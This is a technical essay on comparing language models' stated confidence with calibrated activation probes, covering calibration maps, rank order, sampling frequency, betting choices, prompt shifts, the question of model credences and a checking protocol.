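Training can make the stated numbers more accurate on average and still greatly reduce their value as a check on the probe. Suppose the probe's probability is far too high on 10 percent of answers, and the untrained model's stated number is far too high on 20 percent. If these errors are independent, both figures are far too high on only 2 percent of answers. After the model learns to copy the probe perfectly, both are far too high on 10 percent. The stated number is now far too high half as often as before, but its agreement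 with the probe no longer gives any extra reason to trust the answer.

Miao and Ungar's steering has the same effect, because the probe sets the stated confidence that its score would be compared with. The problem also arises without a probe. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) trains stated confidence toward P(True), the probability the model gives to its own answer being true, so agreement between the two shows that the training worked, not that either is accurate.

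Training on outcomes, as Li and colleagues did with ConfTuner, doesn't force the stated number to repeat a particular probe's mistakes, but the two can still share errors if researchers fit both to the same questions or the same wrong labels. Fitting a new probe after probe-targeted training doesn't restore independence, because the model now computes an approximation of the old probe's score to state it, and the new probe may pick up that approximation from the activations.

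## Checking a stated 70 percent against a calibrated probe

Unless a model has been trained to repeat a probe's output, its stated confidence and the probe give two separate estimates of whether an answer is right. Comparing them requires a common scale. The most direct scale is the frequency of right answers, but measuring it requires graded answers. Without them, researchers can still make some comparisons using rank order, the model's sampling frequency, its betting choices, and the shifts caused by changing the prompt.

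### Two calibrated figures that never match

Read as frequencies, a stated "70 percent" and a calibrated probe's 0.70 both mean that about 70 of 100 answers are right. The stated number refers to answers for which the model states 70 percent, while the probe's number refers to answers with the same probe score.

Suppose a model states 70 percent for 100 answers, of which 70 are right. A probe divides the same answers into two groups:

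| Probe's probability | Answers | Right | Share right | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 | 90% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 16 | 40% | 70% |
| All | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70% |

The stated 70 percent and the probe's probabilities are both perfectly calibrated, but they differ on every answer, by 20 percentage points on 60 answers and by 30 on the other 40. These differences cancel out across the 100 answers, so the probe's average probability is also 0.70.

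A gap on one answer therefore doesn't show that the model misreported its confidence. If the probe assigns an answer a probability of 0.4, the stated 70 percent is still an accurate summary for someone who can't tell the two groups apart. To show a misreport, researchers would need evidence that the model itself distinguished the groups and then stated a number that didn't reflect the difference.

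The probe is still more useful. Its Brier score is 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the stated confidence, and the whole difference comes from resolution.

### Testing both figures against outcomes

Researchers can make a table with stated confidence in the rows and the probe's probability in the columns, then measure accuracy in each cell. The example above has one row, where accuracy follows the probe's probability. If 70 percent of the answers had been right in both columns, the probe would have added no information to the stated confidence in that row, even if it was calibrated over all the model's answers.

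Each figure can also contain information that the other lacks. Here is a made-up case with 1,000 answers:

| | Probe 0.42 | Probe 0.78 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated 42% | 90 of 300 right (30%) | 120 of 200 right (60%) |
| Stated 78% | 120 of 200 right (60%) | 270 of 300 right (90%) |

Both figures are calibrated, because 210 of the 500 answers are right when either figure is 42 percent, and 390 of 500 are right when it is 78 percent. When both are 78 percent, 90 percent of the answers are right, so agreement at 78 percent is stronger evidence of a right answer than either figure alone. When the figures disagree, 60 percent of the answers are right, so neither figure is accurate for those answers.

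Real scores take too many values to fill such a table, so researchers can use a logistic regression instead. Let s be the stated confidence, p the probe's probability and π the chance that the answer is right:

logit(π) = β₀ + β_s · logit(s) + β_p · logit(p)

| Coefficients | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β_s = 1, the others 0 | The stated number is calibrated, and the probe adds nothing to it |
| β_p = 1, the others 0 | The probe is calibrated, and the stated number adds nothing to it |
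| β_s and β_p both above 0 | Each figure improves the prediction made from the other |

For the 1,000 answers, the fit gives about 0.93 for both slopes and −0.34 for β₀. For the 100 answers, the regression can't estimate β_s, because the stated number never varies. β_s is also hard to estimate for models that state only a few different values. Statements of 0 or 100 percent have infinite log-odds, so researchers have to move them slightly toward 50 percent, by an amount they choose beforehand. If the stated and probe probabilities are strongly correlated, both slopes will have large standard errors.

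The test also needs enough answers. In the 100-answer example, the accuracies of 90 and 40 percent have 95 percent margins of about 8 and 15 points, so the difference is clear. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 75 and 65 percent, researchers need about 325 independent answers in each cell, or 650 in total, all with a stated confidence of 70 percent.

Some wrong answers get both a high stated confidence and a high probe probability. Xi and colleagues trained a model to state its probe's score, and neither the probe nor the trained model detected wrong answers that the model gives consistently. Such errors lower the accuracy in the table cell where both figures are high, so the table can show how common they are but not which answers are wrong.

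### What changes when the stated number gets a map too

Researchers usually compare a calibrated probe with the number exactly as the model wrote it. Fitting a calibration map to the stated number as well would seem fairer, but the comparison would no longer test whether that number is calibrated as written. If a model writes 95 percent beside every answer and is right 70 percent of the time, the map turns every 95 into 70. The mapped number is calibrated, but people who read the model's answers still see "95 percent" and are misled.

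*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) shows how much of the scale can come from the labels. The study tested four activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Each model under inspection had learned to hint at one of 20 secret words without naming it, and the oracle had to name the word from the activations. The study compared five sources of confidence on 6,000 answers per oracle.

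They then fitted calibration maps in two ways. One was to split the answers at random, fitting the map on half and testing it on the rest. The other was to fit it on the answers for ten secret words and test it on those for the other ten. These are results for the Qwen3-8B oracle:

| Source of confidence | AUROC | Random split: raw ECE | Random split: ECE after Platt scaling | Split by word: raw ECE | Split by word: ECE after Platt scaling |
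|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the 20 candidate words | 0.940 | 0.081 | 0.016 | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.829 | 0.067 | 0.024 | 0.061 | 0.094 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 0.812 | 0.423 | 0.026 | 0.525 | 0.152 |
| Number the oracle writes | 0.516 | 0.579 | 0.009 | 0.691 | 0.219 |

After Platt scaling on the random split, the oracle's stated confidence had the lowest ECE in the table, although it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. The oracle stated nearly 100 percent every time, and Platt scaling replaced that with the share of right answers in the calibration half. Calibration maps had a similar effect on almost every score for all four oracles. They even worked for the stated confidence of Qwen3.6-27B, which tended to be higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

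The stated confidence was always close to 100 percent, so the raw ECE of 0.691 in the split by word implies that only about 31 percent of the answers were right for the test words. For the words used in fitting, the figure must have been about 52 percent. Platt scaling carried that higher base rate over to the test words, and the difference of roughly 21 points accounts for nearly all the error left after scaling.

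To find out whether a stated "70 percent" is accurate as written, researchers should leave it uncalibrated. If they want to know whether stated confidence contains as much information as the probe, they should calibrate both on the same labeled answers. Comparing a calibrated probe with uncalibrated stated confidence doesn't settle the second question, because a gap may come from the scale alone.

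### Rank order

Researchers can compare stated confidence with probe scores by rank order, whatever their units, by checking whether the answers with high stated confidence also have high probe scores. But two scores can rank answers the same way and still have very different values. A model that states between 85 and 95 percent could rank its answers exactly as a probe with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.6 does.

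Pooling different kinds of questions can make stated confidence and the probe appear to agree much more than they do. Ghosh and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.086 between raw stated confidence and the probe. After they fitted a separate calibration map for each combination of model and question set, the correlation across all combinations rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty.

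Two scores can be strongly correlated across pooled question sets even when they are unrelated within each set. Suppose a model gets 20 percent of one question set right and 80 percent of another, and the sets are equally large. After calibration, both scores scatter around 0.2 in the hard set and 0.8 in the easy one, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The variance between the sets is 0.09 and the variance within them is 0.0025, so the pooled correlation is 0.09/0.0925, or 0.97. Both scores reflect which set a question came from, but neither helps identify which answers within a set are correct. Calculating the correlation within each set removes the effect of the difference in difficulty between sets.

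A fixed cut-off can mislead in a similar way. Ghosh and colleagues calibrated both stated confidence and sampling agreement, then counted how often the two fell on opposite sides of 0.5. Of 842 questions, 86 had only sampling agreement above 0.5, and 9 had only stated confidence above it. Calibrated stated confidence almost never exceeded 0.5 on any question, so this imbalance doesn't show that the model was too cautious. The average difference between the two measures was only −0.006.

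### The model's own sampling frequency

If a model gives the same answer in 70 of 100 attempts, 70 percent seems a natural measure of its confidence in that answer. Researchers can compare this frequency with both the stated number and the probe's output without knowing the right answer, but it doesn't show whether the answer is correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) makes a related distinction about a method that asks a model for several answers with a probability for each. It notes that tests of this method compared the probabilities with how often each answer occurs in a body of text, which differs from the chance that an event holds.

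The frequency also depends on the sampling temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more or less random. If answer i has probability pᵢ at temperature 1 and consists of a single token, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

With two possible answers, a 70 percent chance at temperature 1 becomes 84 percent at temperature 0.5 and 60 percent at temperature 2. Sarfati and colleagues measured the effect of temperature on their 8-billion-parameter forecasting model, using ten attempts at each of 296 questions at each temperature. As they raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, the share of attempts giving the most common answer fell from 66 to 30 percent. Accuracy stayed near 37 percent up to a temperature of about 1.6, and average stated confidence stayed near 50 percent throughout.

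Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, raise the objection that sampling frequency depends on a temperature the user chooses, which makes it hard to treat as the model's confidence. They suggest that it would be non-arbitrary to use the training temperature, usually 1, and sample from all possible tokens. Torrielli and colleagues instead choose the temperature at which average agreement matches accuracy on a few labeled words. Five words were enough, but the best temperature ranged from 1.0 to 2.0 across their oracles. Because this method fits the temperature to labeled outcomes, the frequency no longer provides a scale independent of them.

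### Betting choices

Choices between answering and passing put both figures on the scale of decisions. As before, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points, and the threshold for answering is c/(1 + c). A rule can apply this threshold to the stated number or to the probe. For the 100 answers in the earlier example, the total scores are:

| Penalty c | Threshold | Score when following the stated 70 percent | Score when following the probe |
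|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 55 | 55 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 10 | 42 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0 | 36 |

At the lowest penalty, the model gives every answer under both rules, so the 20- and 30-point gaps between its stated confidence and the probe's probabilities don't matter. At the higher penalties, the probe's rule scores higher because the model gives only the 60 answers with a probability of 0.9.

The model's choices can provide a third figure, but each choice shows only whether its probability is above or below one threshold, so narrowing the range requires testing many different penalties. The inference also depends on the model trying to maximize its points, which the small models tested by Ghosh and colleagues may not have done.

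Sarfati and colleagues told the forecasting model in its prompt that it would be scored with a version of the Brier score, so its best strategy was to state the probability it really expected. The high probabilities it stated were still too high. Either its expectations were wrong or it didn't state the numbers that would maximize its expected score, and the stated numbers alone can't show which.

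### Shifts under a changed prompt

Researchers can also change the prompt and compare how far the stated confidence and the probe's output move. This requires no outcomes. A constant difference between the two doesn't affect the comparison, so the comparison can't detect one. If the stated confidence goes from 70 to 80 percent while the probe's output goes from 0.40 to 0.50, both rise by 10 points and the 30-point gap remains.

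Sarfati and colleagues removed a news article from the forecasting prompt in 1,303 cases and inserted a misleading one in 489. They compared the shift in the model's stated probability with the shift in a probe's output. This probe used attention pooling at layer 20 and was not the one they had chosen for calibration. Across all 1,792 cases, the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57. With direction included, the correlation was 0.64, and the stated probability and probe output moved in the same direction in 84 percent of cases.

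In 107 of the removals, the stated probability moved by more than 5 points but the written reasoning changed no more than it would by chance. The probe score moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 79 percent of these cases. The probe therefore responds to something that affects the forecast but doesn't appear in the reasoning.

Two confidence measures can shift together and still be wrong. The forecasting model openly relied on the misleading evidence on 81 percent of the questions with an inserted article. Two measures can also agree because both barely change when accuracy drops. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested a 2-billion-parameter model on 100 food photographs, with four options for each. When the photographs were made very dark, accuracy fell from 99 to 22 percent, but stated confidence fell by only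 3 points and the average probability of the answer's tokens by 6.

Mismatched shifts are equally hard to interpret, because one can't tell from the shifts alone whether the probe or the stated confidence is the better guide to correctness. In one of Tran's tests, a user tried to persuade the model to change its answer. Before the attempt, the probe was the better guide, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.56 for stated confidence. Afterwards, the probe's AUROC was 0.65 and that of stated confidence was 0.73.

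### Probe and stated confidence on the same answers

In the forecasting study, Sarfati and colleagues directly compared stated confidence with probe scores on 3,020 answers from the 8B model, then on questions from two unfamiliar news sources. They repeated the comparison with probes for two general-purpose models, each tested on 2,960 answers. They had trained the probes on outcomes but did not fit a separate calibration map to either the scores or the stated confidence.

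| Test | Probe ECE | Stated ECE | Probe AUROC | Stated AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B forecaster, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| 8B forecaster, Sky Sports questions | 0.064 | 0.089 | not given | not given |
| 8B forecaster, Al Jazeera questions | 0.140 | 0.178 | not given | 0.587 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

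On the main test, stated probabilities below 0.5 were nearly calibrated, but higher ones were much too high. Answers stated at 0.93 were right 70 percent of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44 percent. Since the probe and the stated probabilities had almost identical AUROCs, lowering the high stated probabilities with a calibration map might remove most of the probe's advantage. The two could still rank different answers highly, so each might add information in a joint regression.

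The probe remained better calibrated on both unfamiliar sources, but its ECE of 0.140 on the Al Jazeera questions makes it a poor standard for checking a stated percentage. On those questions, a 14-point gap between the probe's probability and the stated confidence could easily come from error in the probe.

For the GLM models, the probe also seemed to rank answers better than the stated confidence did. Some of this advantage could have come from answers or probabilities that the model had already written in its reasoning. With these cases removed, the probe's AUROC advantage for GLM-4.5-Air was 0.110 (95 percent confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash, only 423 answers remained, and the interval included zero (−0.006 to 0.111). The evidence that activations contain information missing from the stated confidence is therefore good for GLM-4.5-Air but weak for GLM-4.7-Flash.

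Researchers trained a version of Qwen3-8B to give better-calibrated confidence, then tested it on 580 attempts at competition math problems. After recalibration with isotonic regression, the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.125, compared with 0.143 for the probe. The probe still discriminated better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative, which used token probabilities. The size of the stated confidence's calibration advantage is uncertain, because their paper reports a difference of 0.040, with an interval from 0.009 to 0.074, but the two ECEs differ by only 0.018.

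Ghosh and colleagues show why stated confidence and probe scores must be compared on the same questions. When they used every test question they had for each signal, the ECEs were 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for sampling agreement. The difference between best and worst could easily be due to chance. But stated confidence was available for only 1,166 questions, and each of the other signals for about 2,400. On the 842 questions that had all three, the ECE of sampling agreement was twice that of stated confidence.

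The probe also had a better Brier score than stated confidence on the matched questions. Always forecasting the base rate of 28 percent would give a score of 0.202. Stated confidence lowered that by 15 percent, the probe by 25 percent and sampling agreement by 28 percent. Ghosh and colleagues fitted both stated confidence and the probe to outcomes, so this compares how much information each carries about outcomes rather than how accurate the raw numbers are. But the 842 questions come from ten combinations of model and question set, so part of each improvement may only reflect which combinations were easy.

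### Does the probe measure the model's own confidence?

Even a well-calibrated probe might predict the model's success without measuring any confidence that the model has. A probe trained on outcomes might work like an insurer who predicts a driver's chance of an accident from age and mileage without learning how confident the driver feels. Philosophers call a degree of confidence in a proposition a credence, and they disagree about what it is. In the mentalist view, a credence is a real mental state that helps cause behavior. In the behaviorist view, it is a number that an observer can derive from consistent choices.

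In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) examined the truth probes of Azaria and Mitchell and of Burns and colleagues. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* summarizes their experiments with LLaMA 30B, in which the methods failed to generalize in basic ways. Levinstein and Herrmann also argue that such methods would be unlikely to measure beliefs even if language models have them. One difficulty is that a probe that detects something else that coincides with truth in the training sentences, such as familiarity, can be as accurate as one that detects truth.

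The journal version, *Still no lie detector for language models*, rejects several arguments that models lack beliefs and treats the matter as an empirical question.

Keeling and Street consider it plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. A probe that predicts truth better than chance shows that the activations contain relevant information. The model may not hold that information as a belief, since a probe would also succeed if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. The probe's success also doesn't show that the model represents a degree of confidence for each proposition. A calibrated probe outputs a degree, but its scale comes from the labeled outcomes used to calibrate it.

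Keeling and Street also have doubts about stated confidence. Models learn to imitate human language, including the way people report confidence, and random sampling affects which number appears. Averaging many replies reduces the randomness, but they see no established mechanism that would make the average match a credence.

One reply is that users don't need credences, because someone deciding whether to check an answer needs a probability that matches outcomes, and any observable signal can provide it. Keeling and Street accept that this would suffice for calibration, but point out that many researchers want models to be honest about their internal states. The difference between credences and calibrated probabilities matters for honesty, because a model could produce calibrated numbers by imitating a calibrated person, and those numbers would not measure its own confidence.

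Another reply is that there is evidence the probe measures something the model uses. Sarfati and colleagues conclude that their models' overconfidence is mainly a failure to report information the models have about themselves. The matching shifts give this some support, since we wouldn't expect an arbitrary feature of the question to follow changes in evidence so often. But the probe and the stated number both depend on the prompt, so they could move together without one causing the other. And the forecaster's main problem seems to be the scale of its numbers rather than a failure to report information it has.

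Tran's results fit both interpretations. After the user challenged the model, the probe's scores tracked the answer the model kept rather than the correct one. A supporter of credences can say that the model had become more committed to its answer and the probe detected this, while a skeptic can say that a probe trained on first answers stopped working on a different kind of text.

Changing the activations would be a better test than comparing more scores. Suppose researchers shift them along the probe's direction so that its calibrated probability rises from 0.60 to 0.80. If the probe measures a credence that guides behavior, the model should switch from passing to answering at penalties of 2 and 3, but still pass at a penalty of 5, where the threshold is 0.83. If its choices don't change, the probe predicts success without measuring a confidence that the model acts on. A positive result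 would still be stronger evidence for the behaviorist kind of credence than for the mentalist kind.

### A protocol for the check

The following procedure checks a stated 70 percent against outcomes, without assuming that the probe measures a credence.

1. Choose the event, the prompt and the marking rule beforehand, and record the activations in the same run that produces the answer and the stated number.
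2. Divide the questions into training, calibration and test sets, keeping all attempts at a question together. To find out how the probe does on new topics, keep whole topics together as well.
3. Train the probe on the training set, choose its layer and design on held-out training questions, and fit its map on the calibration set. Leave the stated number raw. For a separate comparison of information, fit a map to it on the same calibration set.
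4. Check on the test set that the probe is calibrated, including among answers stated at about 70 percent. If it isn't, don't use it to judge the stated number.
5. Measure accuracy in each cell of stated confidence and probe probability, using ranges chosen before looking at the outcomes. Fit the joint regression on the same test answers.
6. Calculate error bars by resampling whole questions.

Sarfati and colleagues resample questions in this way. Torrielli and colleagues resample secret words, because the 300 answers about one word all come from the same model under inspection. They also resample words and prompts together to account for differences between prompts.

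The probe's probability for a single answer needs an error bar. Researchers can resample the calibration set with replacement, keeping it the same size, then refit the map from probe scores to probabilities and record the probability it gives that answer. The middle 95 percent of the values from 1,000 repetitions forms an interval. If they also resample the training set and retrain the probe each time, the interval includes uncertainty about the probe's weights. Neither interval covers the choice of layer and probe design, so they should add the range across other probes that did about equally well. On a new kind of question, none of these intervals covers the error from using a map fitted to other kinds of questions.

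Here is what a report might look like for one made-up answer:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 70% |
| Probe's probability, with 95 percent interval | 0.55 (0.46 to 0.64) |
| Range across three equally good probes | 0.50 to 0.66 |
| Test answers stated at 65 to 75 percent, with a probe probability of 0.50 to 0.60 | 70 of 120 right |
| Share of those that are right, with 95 percent interval | 58% (50% to 67%) |

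The interval of 0.46 to 0.64 describes uncertainty about the probability, not about whether this particular answer is right. The cell contains independent questions, and its accuracy suggests that 70 percent is somewhat too high for answers like this one. If the interval had run from 0.46 to 0.74, it would have included 70 percent, and the 15-point gap alone would not have been a reason to correct the stated number.
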